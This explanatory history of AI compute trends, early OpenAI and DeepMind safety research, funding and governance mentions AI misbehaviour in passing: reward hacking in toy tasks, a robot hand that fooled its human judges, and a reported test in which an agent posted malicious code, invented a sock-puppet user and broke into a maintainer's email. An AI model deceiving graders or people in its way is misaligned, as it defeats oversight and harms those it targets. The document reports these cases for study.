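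OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. If the largest run started with $5 million of hardware and the computing used grew by a factor of 11.5 a year, a single run would need $1 trillion of hardware after five years. It would take about six years if chips gave 1.5 times as much performance per dollar every year.

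The growth in compute did slow. OpenAI Five, finished in 2019, used less than half as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* repeated the measurement in 2022 with many more systems. It gives nearly the same growth rate for the years OpenAI had studied, but a much slower one over a longer period.

| Measurement | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
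|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 prominent systems from 2012 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| *Compute Trends* | 31 systems, AlexNet to AlphaZero | 3.7 months | 9.5 times |
| *Compute Trends* | 91 systems, 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| *Compute Trends* | 16 unusually large systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

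*Compute Trends* offers an explanation. Around the end of 2015, with AlphaGo, a few companies began to train systems that used 10 to 100 times more compute than everyone else's. A single line fitted to systems from before and after that jump is too steep, because it mixes a one-time increase in what companies were willing to spend with the yearly growth. Which systems count as very large is partly a matter of judgement, and the slow figure in the fourth row is based on only 16 very large systems.

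Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. That is about a 3,000-fold increase over five years, compared with 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate. OpenAI was right that very fast growth would continue, but it overestimated the annual rate by a factor of more than two.

### What became of the 2017 forecasts

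Sutskever's July email contained unusually specific predictions, and the updates around it contained several more.

| Forecast in June and July 2017 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A program wins at one-against-one Dota 2 | Mid-July 2017 | It won on 11 August 2017 |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network | End of August 2017 | It did not |
| A real robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | In December 2018 Altman was planning to show it early the next year |
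| OpenAI has 120 staff | January 2019 | It had about 100 in March 2019 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | It was not |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | AI proved famous open problems in 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | This took until the mid-2020s |
| Chatbots are convincing but fail the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right: GPT-3 came out in June 2020, and ChatGPT in November 2022 |
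| There is a real chance of AGI from an overnight experiment, given the right algorithm | From 2021 | No laboratory had AGI in 2021 |

Almost every date Sutskever predicted was too early, though several of his boldest predictions came true later. Few researchers in 2017 would have predicted that AI would prove famous open theorems within ten years. He also wrongly expected AGI to come from programs competing in simulated worlds, as in Dota 2, and mentioned chatbots only as something that would appear along the way.

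His most expensive mistake was to expect deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which is a factor of 100,000 over five years. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, a rate that would give about a sevenfold gain over five years. The two figures measure slightly different things in different years, but the gap is enormous. Compute kept growing mainly because laboratories bought far more chips. Increasing compute fivefold each year while performance per dollar grows 1.49 times requires spending about 3.4 times as much each year, close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports.

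This is also why $10 billion was far too little for a company to stay competitive in AI. Sutskever told Musk there was reason to believe AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". By 2026 the largest known data centre alone had the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $30 billion at an assumed $20,000 each. AI companies' yearly investment was approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Sutskever's forecast could still prove right, since chips and methods keep getting cheaper.

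Musk estimated the cost more accurately. In December 2018 he told Sutskever and Brockman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0% without a dramatic change. Earlier that year Karpathy had said that OpenAI could not match Google's resources without Tesla. He described Google as an $800 billion company, and by May 2026 OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion.

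## Safety research at the two laboratories, 2014 to 2019

By the time OpenAI's founders fell out in 2017 over who should control an AGI, a few researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were studying whether anyone would be able to control one. Philosophers and a handful of independent writers had raised the problem of control first, but most people who trained neural networks had ignored them.

### How the concern reached the laboratories

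Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind. He argued that a machine can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent one will not automatically care about people. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both lead to more paperclips. It would also have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it, so good behaviour in a test might prove little. These arguments were philosophical, and machine-learning researchers could test little of them on a computer.

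In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, invited leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. No journalists attended, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Jaan Tallinn, the early DeepMind investor, helped pay for the conference, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). An open letter followed, calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, lists all three DeepMind founders among the signatories, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk. Few people would oppose such a request, so signing it was weak evidence of what a laboratory would later do. But Legg, who had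 called the subject almost taboo in 2008, was now among the signatories, as were research directors from Google and Microsoft.

The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017, at Asilomar, California. Its *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Altman and Dario Amodei, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The institute gave one afternoon to superintelligence, with talks by Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn and a panel that included Musk and Hassabis. The main result, according to CSER (2017), was a list of 23 principles for beneficial AI. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but nobody could enforce it.

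DeepMind's researchers had begun publishing on safety by 2016. That June, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford studied what happens when people interrupt a system that is still learning. If people often stop a robot before it earns its reward, the robot may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong showed that, in theory, Q-learning, the method behind the Atari program, does not have this problem. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, so its estimate does not fall when a person forces a different action.

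### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The same month, Amodei, Olah and colleagues turned the general worry into five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with an office-cleaning robot as the running example. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They avoided superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI.

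| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess, or cover the mess up |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can't keep asking people what is theirs |
| Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
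| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has chosen the wrong objective. If a robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, its objective assigns no value to a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything the robot might damage.

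A more general solution is to penalise change. But if the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its original state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This requires a definition of "nothing", because a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, measured by empowerment, or how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next. But by that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not.

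The other three problems can arise even when the objective is right. Scalable oversight matters when checking the robot's work takes too many resources to do often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift come from the learning process, because a robot has to try actions whose effects it has not yet learned and will later face conditions it never trained on.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark. Much of it reviewed older work, and its proposals for avoiding side effects were admittedly preliminary. Its main contribution was to let researchers work on AI safety without first accepting Bostrom's predictions. It left out a good deal, including deliberate misuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts it with a 2022 list that also covers how to monitor AI systems and how they affect the institutions around them.

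### Learning from human preferences

By June 2017 Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both at OpenAI. With Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, they developed a way to train a system without writing down its objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) focuses first on behaviour that people can recognise but struggle to define. For example, anyone can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula for one using the angles and speeds of its joints.

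Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, so a person would take far too long to score everything the robot does. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to predict what the person would like. The robot starts by moving at random. Every so often, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model learns from these choices, and the robot learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can. Its new behaviour then supplies new clips for the person to compare.

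The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

*P*(A preferred) = e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B)).

Elo ratings, which DeepMind used to compare versions of AlphaGo, work in a similar way. Suppose the totals are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Since e^1.5 is about 4.48 and e^0.5 about 1.65, the model assigns A a probability of 4.48/6.13, or 0.73, and B the remaining 0.27. If the person then chooses B, the error is the negative logarithm of B's probability, 1.31. If the person had chosen A, the error would have been 0.31. Training adjusts the weights to lower A's total and raise B's. If the totals become 1.3 and 0.7, the probability of B rises to 0.35 and the error falls to 1.04.

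People sometimes click the wrong button, but the plain formula barely allows for this. When two totals are ten points apart, it gives the less likely choice a probability of about 0.00005, so one careless answer would produce a very large error. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every probability at 5% or higher. To save effort, they also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

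The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks from Gym that already had a reward formula, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the learning program. With 700 human comparisons, the robots nearly matched ones trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the real reward, they did slightly better than the robots trained on it directly, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

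The Atari results were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues used the seven games from DeepMind's 2013 paper and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. On Beam Rider and Pong, training on 3,300 computer-generated comparisons matched or came close to training on the real score. On Breakout the program reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough comparisons, while DeepMind's DQN had averaged 168. On Q\*bert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Human judgement helped most on Enduro, a racing game. A program that acts at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom earns a reward, but people gave it credit for getting closer. Each result from human comparisons comes from a single training run, so it can be compared only roughly with the results from computer-generated ones.

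OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to do a backflip with 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The robot practised for about 70 hours in the background. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the backflip it produced looked less elegant. They taught another simulated robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. In the game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the program to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The researchers gave the feedback for these tasks themselves, so the results do not show how well an untrained person would do.

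For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated $25 for a day of computing and $36 for five hours of human work at the American minimum wage. Because the human work already cost about as much as the computing, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further.

The method also failed in one set of tests, in which a computer that knew the real reward stood in for the human judges and compared only clips from the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the real reward, and the program exploited the omissions. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because new comparisons could count against the bad behaviour once it appeared.

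New human comparisons did not help in another experiment, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips approved, and the reward model correctly learned to predict their approval. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This solved the problem in that case, but someone had to notice the trick first. In its post, OpenAI warned that the method was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. Amodei also told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017).

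In 2018 researchers from both laboratories extended the method by starting the program off with human demonstrations, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes. OpenAI then applied it to text instead of video clips. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compare two summaries of the same passage, and the reward model learns which kind they prefer. Researchers now call the general method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

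### Gridworlds, reward modelling and debate

In November 2017 Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid-based games for testing whether a program behaves safely. Each game gives the program a visible reward, but the researchers also keep a hidden score for what they really wanted. In one game a box blocks the program's way to a goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can never be moved again. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* uses this test to illustrate why a safe program should avoid changes it cannot undo.

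Another game rewards the program for watering tomatoes, but stepping onto a square with a bucket makes every tomato look watered, much as the cleaning robot could make a room look clean by switching off its vision. DeepMind tested two leading reinforcement learning programs. Unsurprisingly, neither handled the tests satisfactorily, because they had no access to the hidden score. DeepMind regarded the tests about wrong objectives as a challenge to find better ways of specifying what people want, since getting better at earning the visible reward would not be enough.

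In 2018 Leike, Legg and colleagues proposed reward modelling as DeepMind's main approach to the problem. They planned to keep the two-part system from the 2017 paper, in which one network learns what people want and another learns to do it, and apply it to harder and harder tasks. At some point people would no longer be able to judge the work themselves. If an AI wrote a novel, for example, a person would need days to read each attempt. The researchers proposed first using the same method to train simpler assistants to summarise the plot or check the prose. The person would use these assistants to judge the novels, and perhaps later use the novel-writing AI to judge something more difficult. Leike and colleagues called this recursive reward modelling. It depends on judging being easier than doing at each stage, and on the early assistants' small mistakes not growing into large ones.

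OpenAI's *AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, had tackled the same difficulty in May 2018. Two copies of an AI give different answers to a question and then take turns criticising each other, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other might object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first might reply that a faster passport service exists. The person doesn't have to know about passports in advance, because each debater has a reason to point out what the other left out. OpenAI could train the debaters by self-play, as it was already doing with Dota 2.

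Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits. The judge was a network that could see only six pixels of an image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The experiment showed that a weak judge can get useful information from stronger debaters. But these debaters could not misreport a pixel, and a clever debater using words might persuade a person of something false. Debate works only if it is generally harder to defend a lie than to expose one, and OpenAI did not yet have evidence on whether this holds when people argue over difficult questions.

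### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, but according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it could spend the grant on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to make AI more capable.

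Open Philanthropy said it mainly wanted the partnership. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best combined top researchers, leading results and the explicit aim of transforming the world with AI. If such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risks. Karnofsky could encourage safety research and the study of future policy problems from inside OpenAI, which he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a respected laboratory would make safety research more respectable and give people who wanted to do it better careers.

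The organisation had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer. By 2017 it saw no clear disagreement left. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties must have made it easier for Karnofsky to learn what was going on at OpenAI, but they also gave outsiders reason to doubt that he would judge it severely.

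Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was very large for the field. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy over three years, an eighth as much, for MIRI, the institute Legg had singled out in 2008. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting approval from the deal instead, since Open Philanthropy was endorsing it as a safety project by paying for a board seat.

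Open Philanthropy's money mattered more to OpenAI than Hoffman had reason to think. If Open Philanthropy paid all it had promised, it supplied about 22% of the $133.2 million that the non-profit received through 2021, not far behind Musk's share. This weakens the argument that OpenAI wanted only approval, but it strengthens the criticism that a donor that feared a careless race had become one of the main funders of a laboratory in that race.

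What Karnofsky achieved on the board is harder to establish. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter says that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but concedes that it is difficult to show what would have happened without him. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

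### The Charter

In April 2018, less than two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a Charter. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and stated that OpenAI's main duty was to humanity. OpenAI was worried that developers close to AGI might race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to separate agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

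OpenAI would have had to give up a great deal if the promise had ever applied, but it kept the right to decide which projects shared its values. DeepMind was the obvious candidate in 2018, yet seven months before the Charter, OpenAI's founders had written about Hassabis as a possible dictator. The promise also doesn't cover a close race in which each laboratory believes it is ahead. Until the promise applied, OpenAI intended to compete as hard as ever, since it held in the Charter that advocating for safety is not enough and that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

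OpenAI also warned in the Charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sutskever had told Musk much the same privately in January 2016. OpenAI promised to share more of its safety and policy research instead. It first withheld a major model in February 2019, when it began the staged release of GPT-2. Publishing less makes the promise to stop competing harder to keep, because a laboratory cannot easily tell whether a secretive rival has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI.

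OpenAI repeated the promise for several years. When it created its capped-profit company in 2019, it said it would merge with another organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) still cited the clause, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That allows for a joint pause but doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up the lead. OpenAI has also removed "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

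### Whether to work inside

People who joined the safety teams expected to influence the laboratories that might build AGI, and to study the most capable systems before anyone else could. Access to those systems mattered much less in 2017 than it did later, when language models became too expensive for universities to train. One experiment cost $61 for each Atari game, which a university could have afforded. The teams gained more from working alongside people who knew how to make reinforcement learning work, and whom a safety researcher could persuade over lunch.

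Critics replied that safety teams made the laboratories look responsible while the race continued. Open Philanthropy had hoped OpenAI would lend legitimacy to safety research, but Hoffman thought safety research lent legitimacy to OpenAI instead. The history of RLHF supports both views. A small safety team produced a method that almost every developer of language models adopted, which is more influence than most academic researchers ever have. The method also made those models much more useful as products, and so helped to speed up the race. Any influence Amodei and Christiano had inside OpenAI ended when they left, Amodei at the end of 2020 to help found Anthropic and Christiano soon afterwards.

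The argument resumed in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's company. He also joined the board's safety committee, which the foundation says governs safety practices across all of OpenAI. In the replies to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on LessWrong, one critic wrote that the field had to learn why AGI companies had "so heavily captured" AI safety, and that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with low integrity. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions and give up speaking freely, as long as others stayed independent.

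Both had evidence. One commenter quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the safety committee halt a model's release, a power no outside critic has. But Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly. He explained the history after someone asked, and at least one questioner found the explanation reasonable.

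In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two months later, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. A week after that, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano describes such numbers as subjective beliefs.

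The robot hand is an early example of his main worry. Developers train AI systems to earn as much reward as possible, and a system can often earn more by deceiving its grader than by doing the task. In Toronto he gave a recent example, which Field (2026) retells in *'Sock puppets'*. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. This is not quite the same failure, because the agent deceived someone who was in its way rather than its grader. But the agent planned how to deceive a particular person, whereas the robot hand had found a camera angle by trial and error.

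Christiano helped invent the method that most developers now use to teach AI systems what people want, but he doesn't expect improving it to be enough. He told Patel that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

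## How concentrated advanced AI research was, 2017 to 2020

People who joined the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind expected one of the two to be among the first to build AGI. Open Philanthropy committed its $30 million on a similar expectation. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on whether leading means having the most determination to build AGI, the most computing power or the best ideas. Between 2017 and 2020, the two laboratories did not lead in all three.

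### Projects that named AGI as their goal

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group, made the first attempt to count every artificial general intelligence project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European consortium led from Lausanne that was trying to simulate a brain.

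Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth came from a better search, which now included GitHub and Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. They raised the figure for 2017 from 45 to 70. Nearly all the projects the first survey missed were small.

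| Full-time staff, roughly | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 (Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious) |
| 50 or more | 4 (DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain) |

The 68 smaller projects employed about 700 people in total, or roughly ten each, if each was in the middle of its size range. OpenAI alone had about 100 staff in March 2019. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which simulated brains. DeepMind and OpenAI were therefore the only large projects trying to reach AGI mainly through deep learning.

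Fitzgerald and colleagues' survey of artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects is good evidence of which groups aimed to build AGI, but weak evidence of their ability to build it. The researchers left out Google Brain because it concentrated on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. They also left out every other deep-learning group that had not explicitly set out to build AGI, since there were too many to examine one by one. They searched seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Apple, and found no AGI project at any of them. They also found 39 organisations that advertised AGI, perhaps because the term attracted attention, but showed little sign of working on it.

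The survey also found that the number of academic AGI projects fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020, while the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39. Some academic projects ended because the professor in charge retired or took another job. Only 18 of the 72 projects did their own safety work, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that DeepMind and OpenAI were still collaborating on safety. A donor who wanted to influence large organisations openly aiming at AGI had very few to choose from.

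### Who published the most papers

Shortly before Musk told OpenAI's leaders in January 2018 that they were on a path to certain failure, Andrej Karpathy sent him a chart of where papers submitted to that year's ICLR, a leading deep-learning conference, came from. Google had 83 submissions, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that this was an imperfect measure because some companies care less than others about publishing.

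Google was clearly the largest single source, but the chart shows it was less dominant than Musk thought. The four universities together had submitted between 80 and 120 papers, about as many as Google or more. Later that day Karpathy wrote that Google owned "about a third of all research". If Google's 83 papers had been a third of the submissions, the total would have been about 250, with only 50 to 90 from outside Google and the four universities. Karpathy may have meant research beyond this conference, but he gave no source for the figure.

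In a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman answered that OpenAI did not encourage people to write papers and did not try to maximise the number accepted. He expected OpenAI to have the field's highest ratio of accepted papers to people submitting them, but offered no numbers. It suited him to dismiss a measure on which OpenAI did badly. Still, a count of conference papers leaves out OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

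Across the leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Paper counts probably understate how much research companies were doing, because researchers publish less once they work for one. Researchers who move permanently from a university to industry write 65% fewer papers a year on average, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

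Counting papers also gives influential and forgotten papers equal weight. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares papers by their funding and reports that those funded by large technology companies have more influence, as measured by citations. They are also more insular and rely more on recent work. Citations are a better guide to influence than the number of papers, but they partly reflect the fame of the authors and their employers.

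### Access to computing power

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) argued in *The De-democratization of AI* that computing power was an important reason some organisations pulled ahead. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less. Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a natural experiment because few people had expected it and it suddenly made GPUs valuable for research.

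To measure the effect of this surprise, they had to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without it. Suppose that, until 2012, the number of company papers at an AI conference was always halfway between the numbers at two other conferences. If those two had 20 and 40 company papers in 2018, a reasonable estimate for the AI conference would be 30. If it actually had 74, the effect would be 44 additional papers.

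Ahmed and Wahed did this statistically for all ten AI conferences at once. For conference *i* in year *t*, their estimate of the number of papers without the surprise was

α_i + η_t + λ_i · *f*_t + β · *x*_it.

The first term is the conference's usual level, and the second is a change that affects every conference that year. *f*_t represents hidden trends that several conferences share, and λ_i measures how closely this conference follows them. *x*_it is the total number of papers at the conference, which keeps general growth from being counted as growth by one group. The effect is the actual number minus the estimate, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012.

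| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year | Change when authors share the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

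The middle column gives every group with an author on a paper full credit for it, so a joint paper by Google and Stanford adds one to both. The last column splits the credit for each paper among its authors, then splits each author's share among their employers. If Yann LeCun, who worked for both Facebook and New York University, wrote a paper with someone at Google, the companies would get three-quarters of the credit and his university a quarter. With this fairer method, the companies' gain is smaller but the universities' losses are more widespread. Universities ranked between 51 and 500 lost about 31 papers a year at each AI conference.

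The leading universities gained largely because companies chose to work with them. Papers that companies wrote with universities rose by 41 per conference, and the top 50 universities contributed to 26 of those. Papers that companies wrote alone rose by only 8. The gains were also uneven among companies, and when Ahmed and Wahed removed the ten largest technology firms, the increase for all companies fell from 47 papers to 20. Over the whole twenty years, Microsoft alone published 3,302 papers at the AI conferences, more than the 3,173 published by all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges in the United States combined.

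The method passed two checks. Ahmed and Wahed applied it to software engineering conferences, where deep learning should have made little difference, and found no effect. They also ran it as if deep learning's unexpected rise had come in 2009, and again found no effect. The rise of deep learning almost certainly changed who published AI research.

The evidence that computing power caused the change is weaker. Deep learning also made companies expect profits from AI, so they hired the people who wrote the papers. Ahmed and Wahed point out that the gap was small until 2014 and grew quickly after 2016, as researchers began to use far more chips, but companies were also hiring faster in those years. The vocabulary of the papers shows that large technology companies focused more on deep learning than universities did. That fits a shortage of chips at universities, but it doesn't prove that the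 shortage kept anyone from publishing.

In the decade after 2013, academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform grew 25-fold, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had an annual budget of $90 million.

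Companies dominated the largest systems much more than they dominated conference papers. They built about 11% of the largest AI models around 2010 and 96% around 2021. On 20 standard tests in areas such as image recognition and translation, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading system 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. By 2021, image-recognition models from companies were on average 29 times the size of those from universities.

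Few universities could have trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and training costs have since risen much faster than any university's budget. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 1,800 in six years.

These figures are better evidence about large companies than about OpenAI and DeepMind. Ahmed and Wahed counted DeepMind's papers as Google's, and OpenAI was not one of the 46 large companies. DeepMind had access to exceptional computing power through its owner. By Sutskever's estimates, OpenAI had less than 1% as many GPUs as Google Brain in July 2017, which put its computing resources closer to those of a well-funded university than to Google's.

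### Professors and students who left

Companies could also gain by hiring people who would otherwise have taught. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had taken jobs in industry or started companies. They narrowed 14,532 profiles to 4,086 people who had held tenured or tenure-track posts, then checked each career by hand. They found 211 departures between 2004 and 2018, including one in 2004 and 40 in each of 2017 and 2018.

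A third of the 211 also kept a university post, as Hinton and LeCun did. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 senior professors, the most of any university, and the University of Washington lost eight senior professors and four junior ones. At universities that lost someone, the people who left in a typical year before 2012 accounted for about 5% of citations of the AI faculty's work. By 2018 that share was almost 19%, so companies were increasingly hiring the most influential people.

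Google and DeepMind together hired the most professors, 22, or just over a tenth of those who left. Amazon hired 16, Microsoft hired 12, and 62 professors started their own companies. The true numbers are higher, because Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn, which does not include everyone. When they checked four universities, their search had found 71% of the AI professors. The search also excluded Europe, so it missed the three Oxford professors whom DeepMind hired in 2014.

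Gofman and Jin then asked whether the departures harmed students. They followed 504 people who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI start-ups, and compared how many founders each university produced after losing more or fewer professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of senior professors four to six years before graduation was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders, and the start-ups raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation had no clear effect, which would make sense if those students had already learned from the professors before they left.

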